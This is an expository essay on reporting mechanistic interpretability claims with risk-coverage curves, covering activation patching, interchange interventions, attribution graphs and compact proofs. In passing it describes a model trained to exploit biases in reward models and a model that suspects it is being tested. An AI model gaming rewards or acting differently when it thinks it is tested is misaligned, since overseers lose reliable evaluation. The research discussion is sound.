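# Risk-Coverage Curves for Reporting Interpretability Claims

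## Selective prediction and mechanistic explanation: the background

A risk-coverage curve plots a predictor's error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it answers. Engineers draw these curves for classifiers that can abstain, such as a program that reads medical scans and passes the doubtful ones to a doctor. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, try to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. An explanation of this kind may hold for some inputs and fail for others, but researchers usually report one score averaged over all of them. They could instead treat the explanation like a classifier that can abstain, by specifying which inputs it doesn't cover and reporting an error rate for the rest. Few studies have done this, so anyone who tries must combine two literatures that developed separately.

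### Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier is a function f that assigns a label to each input x, for example a digit to a picture of handwriting. A selective classifier adds a second function, the selector g, with g(x) = 1 where the classifier answers and g(x) = 0 where it abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and judged the pair (f, g) by two quantities:

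coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over the input distribution. With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate on the inputs that the classifier answers. Without the division by coverage, a selector that abstained at random would seem to reduce errors simply because the classifier answered less often. Coverage also depends on the distribution, so a rule that accepts nine in ten printed digits may accept only a third of scrawled ones.

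Neither number means much alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a selector can reach zero risk trivially by rejecting every input. (Strictly the ratio is then 0/0, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define selective risk only where coverage is above zero.)

The idea of letting a classifier abstain long predates the term "selective prediction". C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, formalised it in papers of 1957 and 1970. He assigned one penalty to a wrong answer and another to a refusal, so the best policy is to refuse whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for refusing. That penalty is hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine setting it for an autopilot that hands the car back to its driver. A risk-coverage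 curve doesn't require a penalty, because it shows every available trade-off and whoever bears the consequences can choose among them. Little is lost by leaving the penalty unset, because Franc and colleagues prove that an optimal rule takes the same form whether the aim is to minimise the total penalty, to maximise coverage under a ceiling on risk, or to minimise risk above a floor on coverage. The classifier answers where its expected loss is below some threshold, with a possible coin toss for inputs exactly at it.

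In practice nobody knows the expected loss on each input, so the designer uses a confidence score instead, and the classifier answers only when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the classifier answer more inputs, and plotting risk against coverage at each threshold gives the curve.

Suppose a classifier handles ten inputs, ranked from most to least confident, and gets the 5th, 8th, 9th and 10th wrong.

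| Inputs answered | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4 | 40% |

The curve jumps to 20%, falls to 14% and then climbs to 40%. It jumps because the classifier was fairly confident but wrong at rank 5, and it falls because the next two answers are correct and dilute the error rate. An ideal score would rank all four errors last, so the curve would stay at zero up to coverage 0.6 and then only rise. Geifman and El-Yaniv say that one cannot expect such a score. At full coverage, the risk is 40% under any score because it depends only on the classifier.

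Below full coverage, risk depends on both the classifier and the selector, and the choice of selector can make a large difference. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the largest of the network's output scores, and the second measured how much the output varied when they randomly switched off some neurons over repeated runs. At 60% coverage, the classifier erred on about 10% of the answered images with the first score and on more than 20% with the second.

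On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images in ten classes, their network was right 93.5% of the time with no abstention. When they asked for at most 1% error, it answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. The rejected fifth of the images therefore held nearly nine in ten of the errors. This is the favourable case for selective prediction, in which mistakes are concentrated in certain inputs and the score is a good guide to which ones. If mistakes fall evenly across inputs, or the score is uninformative, the expected curve is flat and abstaining does not lower the expected error rate.

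Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) describes this area as the leading metric for such systems. A serious report also puts confidence bounds on the area, since ten inputs are far too few to establish any of the rates in the table.

### Circuits, patching and interchange interventions

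A neural network turns an input into an output through many components. Each component takes in numbers, called activations, from earlier components and passes its own on to later ones. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position.

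A network can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, but the whole graph is far too large to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Its nodes may be whole components or "features", which are smaller units of representation within the activations. Some definitions are stricter. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), for example, requires a circuit to be the smallest subgraph that faithfully reproduces the behaviour on a given task.

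*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the usual way to find a circuit. The researcher starts with a dataset that exemplifies a behaviour, represents the model as a graph, and extracts a sparse subgraph whose components are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, or both. The circuit is therefore a finding about the inputs in that dataset, and that it applies to other inputs is a guess. *Certified Circuits* cites earlier work in which explanations appeared faithful on the data that produced them but did not generalise.

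To test whether a component matters, researchers use activation patching. It needs two prompts, a "clean" one that elicits the behaviour and a "corrupted" one that does not. Take "The capital of France is" as the clean prompt and "The capital of Italy is" as the corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions:

- In noising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs the clean prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the model stops answering "Paris", the patch has broken the behaviour.
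- In denoising, the researcher saves activations from the clean prompt and writes one of them into the corrupted run. If "Paris" now appears where "Rome" should be, the patch has restored the behaviour.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such tests, labels noising a measure of necessity and denoising a measure of sufficiency. The same operation can test a whole circuit. In *MechRL* (2026), the model runs on the clean input while every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the corrupted run, so the circuit must reconstruct the behaviour by itself. The score depends on how much the patched model's next-word probabilities differ from the intact model's.

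These tests locate the parts that matter but give only indirect evidence of what each part computes. An interchange intervention goes further by checking the network against a stated algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) set out the approach, in which the researcher pairs parts of the network with variables in a readable algorithm, makes the same swap in both, and compares the outcomes.

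A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers perfectly. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds the third separately, and then adds it to their sum. Under this hypothesis, a hidden neuron called L3 carries the sum of the first two numbers.

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 3, 5). The partial sum is 4 and the output is 9.
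2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The partial sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to the base input, but replace its partial sum with the one from the source. The algorithm now computes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Do the same to the network. Run it on the source, save the value of L3, then run it on the base with that value written over L3.

If the network outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed one test. An output of 9 would suggest that L3 plays no part in the sum, and 15 would suggest that it carries the whole total. An output of 12 would be ambiguous, because L3 could be carrying either the first number alone (4 + 3 + 5) or the sum of the last two (1 + 11). One pair of inputs is rarely conclusive, so researchers run many.

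Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests that the explanation passes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over every ordered pair of base and source inputs, but note that in practice one samples pairs at random because there are too many to run. An accuracy of 1 means that the algorithm accounts for the network's behaviour under every swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) considers a perfect match unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks, so the field needs a graded score. *PLOT* (2026) still uses the measure in essentially this form.

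Geiger and colleagues also give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes two true-or-false inputs and correctly computes "and" for all four possible combinations, outputting true only if both inputs are true. The proposed explanation is that one hidden neuron carries the first input and a second neuron carries the other. Swapping each of the two neurons for all 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 tests. The network fails six, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

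The published weights show why. The network outputs true when the values of its two hidden neurons add up to more than 1. On (true, true) the values are 0.50 and 0.55, which add up to 1.05. But each neuron also responds slightly to the input it is not supposed to represent. The first neuron's value is only 0.45 on (true, false), and the second's is only 0.50 on (false, true). When a swap combines those two values, the algorithm's answer is true, but the network's sum is 0.95, so it outputs false.

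All six failures are of this type. The algorithm's answer is true in eight of the 32 tests, and the network passes only two of those, the two in which base and source are both (true, true) and the swap changes nothing. The 81.25% average therefore doesn't show that the network fails every test in which base and source differ and the answer should be "true". When failures are this concentrated, readers learn more from a description of where they occur than from the average.

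### Putting an explanation in the classifier's place

To apply selective prediction to mechanistic explanation, we treat the explanation as the predictor f. A failed intervention test corresponds to a wrong label, and "no claim here" corresponds to a refusal to answer. The selector g determines, for each input, whether the researcher asserts the explanation or withholds it. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the researcher asserts it, and selective risk is the rate of failed tests on those inputs.

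If the tests are interchange interventions, selective risk at full coverage, meaning no abstention, is exactly 1 minus interchange intervention accuracy. The curve therefore adds new information only at lower coverage.

The ten-input table can also represent tests of an explanation, with one test on each of ten prompts. Four failures give an accuracy of 60%, and most readers would reject the explanation on that basis. The curve also shows that none of the failures occurred on the four prompts where the researcher was most confident. The explanation may be correct for one kind of prompt, while the network does something different on the others. Four passes cannot establish that, but they are a reason to test the narrower claim on more prompts of the same kind, which the accuracy score alone would not provide.

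Even the definitions used in selective prediction do not fit mechanistic explanation perfectly. A label belongs to one input, but an interchange test involves two, so a researcher has to decide whether both must be in the covered set for the test to count.

A more fundamental difference is what counts as an error. A classifier makes an error when its output differs from the true label. The labels exist before anyone trains the classifier, and two people who use the same test set will count the same errors. An explanation is judged against the network's own behaviour under tests that somebody chose, regardless of whether the network's answers are correct. If a network adds 1, 3 and 5 and gets 8, a good explanation of it must also give 8.

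This makes the interpretability researcher's work easier in one respect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that we can measure and manipulate the smallest parts of a neural network exactly, unlike those of the weather or an economy. Researchers can therefore run a practically unlimited number of tests without needing human annotators to provide the answers.

The theory of causal abstraction, however, does not settle which interventions a researcher should run. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) acknowledge this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, where they study a language model trained on the same three-number task. The formal definition in *Causal Abstraction* leaves the researcher to specify the distribution of interventions, and the score can depend heavily on it. In the adding network, if the base is (1,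 3, 5) and the source is (2, 2, 6), both partial sums are 4. The algorithm's answer after the swap is still 9, so a neuron with no role would pass. A test set full of such pairs would make almost any explanation of this network look good. In the extreme case, where base and source are always the same input, interchange intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task, and the "and" network would score 100%.

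The established methods of testing mechanistic hypotheses also disagree with one another. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared three of them in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* and found that each accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. Classification does not have this problem, because the correct label for an image does not depend on the evaluation protocol.

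A sceptic could object that interventions often put a network into a state that no real input would produce. The "and" network fails only in such states, so the sceptic would not count those failures against an explanation of how it behaves on ordinary inputs. The usual reply is that an explanation is a claim about how the network reaches its answers, and ordinary inputs alone cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers. That seems right as far as it goes, but some evidence supports the sceptic's worry. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits on four language-model tasks. Depending on the search method, the standard faithfulness test ranked the circuit that was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour higher between 13.2% and 24.4% of the time. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the circuit's operating conditions, and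 some circuits tolerate the change better than others for reasons unrelated to how well they describe the model.

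## Which explanations should come with a coverage figure

Only some findings about a network need a risk-coverage curve, depending on whether the claim is about at least one input, most inputs or all inputs. Researchers make all three kinds of claim, sometimes in the same paper, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

### Existence, rate and universal claims

An existence claim has the form "this network contains a mechanism that does X". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) makes several such claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. In one experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a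 different line that ended in "habit". One clear case establishes that the model can plan a rhyme, and finding no planning in a hundred other poems would not overturn that. An existence claim therefore doesn't need a risk-coverage curve, but it may need a count of attempts, because a test with a 5% chance of passing by luck will produce two or three false discoveries, on average, over 50 prompts.

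A rate claim has the form "this mechanism accounts for the behaviour on most inputs". Lindsey and colleagues come close to making one when they mention finding planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. To interpret that coverage figure, a reader would need to know how they chose the poems. To work out the selective risk, the reader would also need to know how often suppressing the features changed the rhyme in the half that had them. For the other half, the researchers suggest that the model may not always plan, or that their tool may have missed the relevant features, and only the first of these would be a fact about the model.

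The same paper makes a more complete rate claim, about a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the scoring systems used in training. One feature, which represents those biases, was active in all 100 short dialogues that Lindsey and colleagues tried, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the dialogue formatting. They describe the inputs, give the counts, include a control and leave no input out, so a single figure at full coverage is enough. The claim is still only about when the feature is active, which is weaker than a claim about what it causes.

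A universal claim has the form "nothing else produces this behaviour". Such a claim can easily be wrong, as the deliberately biased model shows. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", and suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". Lindsey and colleagues found that several other pathways, which start from general features for recipes, pushed the model towards "chocolate" more strongly than the bias features did, so the change in answer does not show that the bias features alone produced it.

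A curve that stops short of full coverage cannot support a universal claim. If an explanation has 95% coverage and no errors, the network may still do something different on all of the remaining 5% of inputs. Even full coverage is not enough if the tests are only a sample. When 100 out of 100 random tests pass, the failure rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. The researcher can test every input, find a proof, or narrow the claim to "on prompts of this form, nothing else produces the behaviour". Narrowing is legitimate as long as the published claim states the restriction.

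### The quarter of prompts in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a more readable model to imitate part of it. This replacement model has 30 million features in place of Haiku's MLP neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the output. Where the replacement model differed from Haiku, they added "error nodes", which make up the difference but have no interpretation. They then tested the graph's predictions by intervening on Haiku itself. For example, the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

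"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are all successes, and the paper calls them existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They need no risk-coverage curve if they are only meant to show that a mechanism exists. But the introduction also states that the model "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps internally. That is a claim about how often something happens, so it should come with a coverage figure.

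The quarter looks like an unusual kind of coverage figure, because the method produces a new explanation for every prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations who replicated the method on smaller models, call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but cannot directly show how it adds numbers in general. In selective prediction terms, the predictor is the whole procedure that turns a prompt into a graph, and coverage is the share of prompts for which the researchers stand by the result.

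A finding about one prompt also may not extend to a paraphrase of it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) attacked the readable stand-ins for five families of open models by replacing a single word with a synonym. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change, dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either set. Averaged over layers, this overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, which means that very roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same. Some of the change comes from the models themselves, since in one experiment 21% of these edits also altered the underlying model's next-word prediction.

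Lindsey and colleagues would have needed a published set of prompts, a count of failed tests and, most importantly, a rule for "satisfying" fixed in advance to turn the quarter into a point on a curve. The rule might accept a graph only if error nodes carry less than a certain share of the influence on the output. (That share measures completeness within one prompt, not coverage.) Without a rule, a researcher may find a graph satisfying partly because the interventions came out well, and this selection itself lowers the error rate among accepted graphs. A feeling of insight is also weak evidence, given the "dead salmon" critique that some methods yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

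As a precaution, Lindsey and colleagues chose feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to run validation experiments only after picking their case studies. Counting passes and failures over all the accepted prompts would have been a fairly small further step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team tries 200 prompts, a strict rule accepts 50 graphs, and the interventions contradict five of them. Coverage is 25% and selective risk is 10%. A looser rule accepts 100 graphs, which raises coverage to 50%. If the interventions contradict 12 of those, risk rises only to 12%, and the original coverage was low because the rule was strict. If they contradict 45, risk rises to 45%, and 25% was close to the most the method could cover reliably. A reader given only the figure "about a quarter" can't tell which case applies.

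A curve would also have made later progress easier to measure. The original graphs took the model's attention patterns as given, so they missed the important step whenever attention performed it. On a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention and found heads that favour features marking a correct answer. They support the extension with case studies, but with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed rule, they could also have reported how far coverage rose above a quarter at the same risk.

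Other researchers have changed the unit of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through a model's own MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the neurons were as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into readable parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) moved further from circuits in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, training one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

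The descriptions can include false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring positions in the text. Researchers could therefore assert only the statements that recur at least k times, and vary k to draw the curve. The accuracy of the rebuilt activation looks much less suitable as a selector. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a version started from implausible statements rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as one started from plausible statements, although 99.3% of the first version's statements were implausible.

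### Arguments for and against the format

The format is useful mainly because it exposes cherry-picking. If researchers publish every prompt they tried and their rule for accepting an explanation, readers can see how much they left out and apply the rule to new prompts. Researchers can still cherry-pick earlier, by choosing prompts they expect to work. The curve is therefore only as trustworthy as the choice of prompts, so it is better if someone else chooses them or the researchers commit to them before they start.

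The format also allows a fair comparison between methods. One method might explain 20% of inputs and be wrong on 5% of those, while another explains 60% and is wrong on 15% of those. To tell which is better, researchers need to compare their error rates at the same coverage. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues similarly controlled for sparsity when they compared designs for the readable stand-in on 260 prompts. They plotted each design's score against the number of features active at once, so that no design could win just by using more features. Matching coverage has a problem that matching sparsity doesn't, because two methods may each explain a quarter of the prompts without having any in common. Researchers should therefore also report how much the accepted sets overlap.

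Critics can fairly complain that these figures are falsely precise, because deciding whether an intervention contradicts a graph takes judgement and the samples are often small. One failure in ten tests gives a risk of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A phrase such as "about a quarter" is no more certain, and it gives the reader no way to work out the uncertainty. A number is better in this respect only if the interval appears next to it.

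A more serious problem is that researchers will turn to short, formulaic prompts if reviewers reward high coverage. In a test set of 900 simple prompts and 100 difficult ones, a method that explains only the simple ones reaches 90% coverage. Reporting coverage separately for each type of prompt would expose this, as would using a test set drawn from real use, but somebody still has to decide which types matter.

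The format also fits poorly with exploratory work. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability a "pre-paradigmatic field" and compare their method to a microscope, whose worth depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They consider qualitative investigation the best way to judge a method's value. Fixing a standard for "satisfying" in advance assumes that researchers already know what a good explanation will look like, and in a new field they may not. This seems a decisive objection to requiring a curve from everyone, but a weak one to requiring a curve for rate claims, because exploration mostly produces existence claims.

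Pressure for stricter standards is growing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites recent arguments that interpretability claims should be falsifiable and reproducible, and it proposes a common evaluation framework with five dimensions. Requiring claims to be falsifiable and reproducible would not by itself make anyone report coverage, because a claim about a single prompt can be both.

### Compact proofs

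A mathematical proof can cover every input, so it is the natural alternative to a risk-coverage curve. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The researchers also worked out how the models do the task. Each model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to most.

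They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy without running every input. In the proof, they had to assume the worst possible behavior from any part of a network they did not understand.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's three pathways separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
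| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify two of the components | 61.0% | 2 million |

The models are right 99.9% of the time, but the proof guarantees only 70.2% accuracy because its worst-case assumptions are more pessimistic than the networks' actual behavior. The lower figure does not mean that the explanation fails on three inputs in ten. Gaps in the researchers' understanding lower the guaranteed accuracy in a compact proof, but lower coverage in a selective report. The proof supports a statement about all inputs, which no sampled curve can do. But that statement is only about accuracy, and a high bound does not rule out that other mechanisms contribute.

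Whether the approach can work for large models is doubtful so far. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended it to the MLP layers of small networks that do modular arithmetic, aiming to bound a layer's behaviour from its weights without evaluating it on every input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tackles another bottleneck, that someone has to write each proof by hand. It outlines how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that extracts one set of features across many layers. The bound grows from layer to layer:

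error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 102.3, even if the actual errors mostly cancel out. With current crosscoders, the bounds for a whole model are too loose to guarantee anything, and only the bounds for a single MLP layer are informative. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and Ladner and Althoff pursue guarantees over a limited region of inputs, which are a compromise between such proofs and sampling.

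### Explanatory virtues and practical tasks

An error rate measures only one quality of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to a case in which two research teams produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of the same model. To choose between rivals, they draw a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. The ones they consider most important are simplicity, success on new data (which they call fruitfulness), and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve

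log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data. They rate compact proofs as promising because these take many of the virtues into account.

A risk-coverage curve measures fruitfulness if the tests use new inputs, but it does not measure simplicity. It could therefore mislead, because a researcher can nearly always reduce selective risk by adding exceptions ("except in questions", "except after a comma"). Each exception improves the curve but makes the explanation more complex. A sensible reader would count the selector, which contains these exceptions, as part of the explanation and mark the explanation down for length.

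Others would judge interpretability by whether it helps with a practical task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this approach "pragmatic" and contrasts it with an "ambitious" one that seeks complete mechanistic understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count practical usefulness as a type of fruitfulness. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues want the field to focus more on gaining practical insights with the tools it already has.

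Success on a task can make a coverage figure unnecessary, as in an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. An early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The generated descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The team followed this lead to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Because the team could inspect the data directly, a false lead would only have wasted time, and readers don't need an error rate for the descriptions to accept the result.

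But when the same tool indicates that a model privately suspects it is being tested, the user depends on the explanation itself and would want to know how often explanations of this type are wrong and on which inputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check such readings against the truth. They can check only that the readings become more common where one would expect, for example in test transcripts compared with ordinary use.

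### Doubts about explaining large models at all

Some critics expect mechanistic explanation of large models to fail however researchers report it. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must discard nearly everything. It would keep the general patterns but lose the edge cases, where they think risks often arise. Among the disappointments they list is a months-long analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model, which identified a group of neurons that seemed responsible for a task, but those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. They also report that Google DeepMind gave less priority to sparse autoencoders after these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

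Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" looks too strong now that a tool of this kind has helped to find faulty training data. Their argument about compression still holds, because a few sentences about one activation don't come close to describing the whole mechanism. It also limits what we could conclude from a high coverage figure. Coverage weights inputs by how common they are, so an explanation could cover 99% of ordinary use and omit every case they worry about.

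Even supporters of mechanistic interpretability accept that it rests on an unproven assumption. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that humans can understand the algorithms that let neural networks generalise. They argue that the field is intractable without it. The principle could be true of some behaviours and false of others, and coverage figures would help to find out which. If successive methods explained a growing share of a fixed and varied set of prompts at the same error rate, the case for the principle would be stronger. A long plateau would weaken it, although it could also mean that researchers had not yet found the right tools.

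## Fixing the inputs, the tests and the errors before measuring

The same explanation can score well on one set of tests and badly on another, so a researcher should settle what both axes measure before drawing a curve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides a compact way to do this. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network, such as what the network would output if a certain neuron had a certain value. The researcher states how often each question comes up (a distribution written μ), which explanations are admissible, and how to measure the distance D between two answers. The risk of an explanation e is the average distance:

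risk(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

One example is the failure rate of interchange tests, where D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Selective risk takes the average over the covered inputs only.

### From the behaviour to the loss

The first choice is which behaviour the circuit must reproduce. In one common task, a language model reads that a war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17–, and any ending above 32 makes sense. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* counts a circuit as correct on this task if it gives a later year. On its other tasks, the circuit must give the same answer as the intact model, even when the model is wrong. If the model answers 60 and the circuit answers 45, the circuit meets the first standard but not the second. An explanation of the model should meet the second, which can be hard. A published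 circuit for completing documentation in Python code matched the model's answers only 34% of the time.

The next step is to fix the input distribution. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences. The sentences fell into two groups according to their template, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. In one case, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". The intact model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability, but with the other sentence's circuit it favoured the wrong form by 0.22.

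"Subject-verb agreement" is too vague a description of the inputs, because coverage depends on the mix of templates. If an explanation holds only for one group of templates, its coverage is 90% when nine in ten test sentences come from that group and 50% when half do. The researcher should list the templates, their shares and any filters. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported that their interpretable replacement for a small language model predicted the same next word as the model in half of cases, after they excluded words that the model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Including the high-confidence words would probably have raised the figure.

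The choice of interventions can determine whether an explanation passes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy network that copies a true-or-false input into two neurons, A and B, and outputs true if either neuron is true. If the only test is to run the network with every neuron outside the proposed circuit set to false, the circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all reproduce the output perfectly. Four more tests could set A to true, A to false, B to true and B to false. "A alone" then gives the wrong prediction when B is set to true and the input is false, and when A is set to false and the input is true. If all five tests are run equally often, its risk is 20%. If the first test makes up nine in ten runs and the other four share the rest equally, its risk is only 2.5%.

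Some tests are almost certain to pass. Ameisen and colleagues note that when they suppress one feature, the direct effect on the next feature is nearly certain to match their graph because of how they set up the intervention. If the graph claims that feature A activates B and B activates C, only the effect on C is a real test. Suppose the effect on C contradicts the graph in 20 of 100 cases. A researcher who also counted the 100 near-certain successes on B would report a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%.

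The strength and location of an intervention also affect the result. In one of their examples, reversing a group of features had only a minor effect on the output, but reversing it at five times the strength had a clear effect. (Certified fidelity scores are also sensitive to intervention strength.) They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Choosing layers this way is reasonable when looking for a mechanism, but it would bias a failure rate downwards, so the researcher should fix the strength and the layers in advance.

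The unit is whatever the selector accepts or rejects. It could be a prompt, a template or a whole task, but it should not be a single test. If researchers could drop individual tests, they could discard a prompt's failures and keep its successes, and readers could not tell from the remaining risk which inputs the explanation covers. The unit also determines the sample size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran each prompt three times, with replacement activations from three different prompts, and averaged the results, so its 100 prompts count as 100 observations, not 300.

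The last choice is the loss. The 0–1 loss, which counts disagreements, is easy to interpret but ignores their size. A tiny change can flip the answer when the top two answers are almost equally probable, while a large change may leave a confident answer the same. A divergence between the two sets of output probabilities measures the size of these changes. The most common one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, has no upper limit. Wu and colleagues found that it was infinite for one model because the computer had rounded some probabilities down to zero, and one infinite value makes the average infinite. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, always lies between 0 and 1.

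Many circuit studies instead report how much of the network's preference the circuit recovers. They measure how far the logit difference (the raw score for the right answer minus the raw score for a wrong one) shifts between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Faithfulness is the circuit's shift divided by the network's, and "unfaithfulness" is the distance of that ratio from 1. The ratio is unreliable when the network's own shift is small, as these invented numbers show.

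| Prompt | Network's shift | Circuit's shift | Absolute gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 10 |

The circuit misses by the same amount on both prompts, but the average unfaithfulness is about 5. Wu and colleagues prefer to add up the shifts over all prompts before dividing, which gives less weight to prompts like the second. Here, the two errors then cancel and the pooled unfaithfulness is zero. Neither version makes a good risk axis. With the average of ratios, a selector could lower the risk just by rejecting prompts on which the network barely shows the behaviour. Reporting the 0–1 loss alongside either total variation distance or the average absolute gap avoids both problems.

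### Three meanings of "coverage"

So far, "coverage" has meant a share of inputs. Interpretability researchers also discuss how much of the computation on a single input an explanation accounts for, and statisticians use "coverage" for a property of confidence intervals. A method for computing 95% intervals has 95% coverage if the intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. All three can appear in one result. An explanation might cover 80% of prompts, account for 70% of the computation on each of them, and fail 5 of 100 tests, with a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 1.6% to 11.3%. Reports are clearer if "coverage" refers only to inputs, "completeness" to the computation and "confidence level" to the interval.

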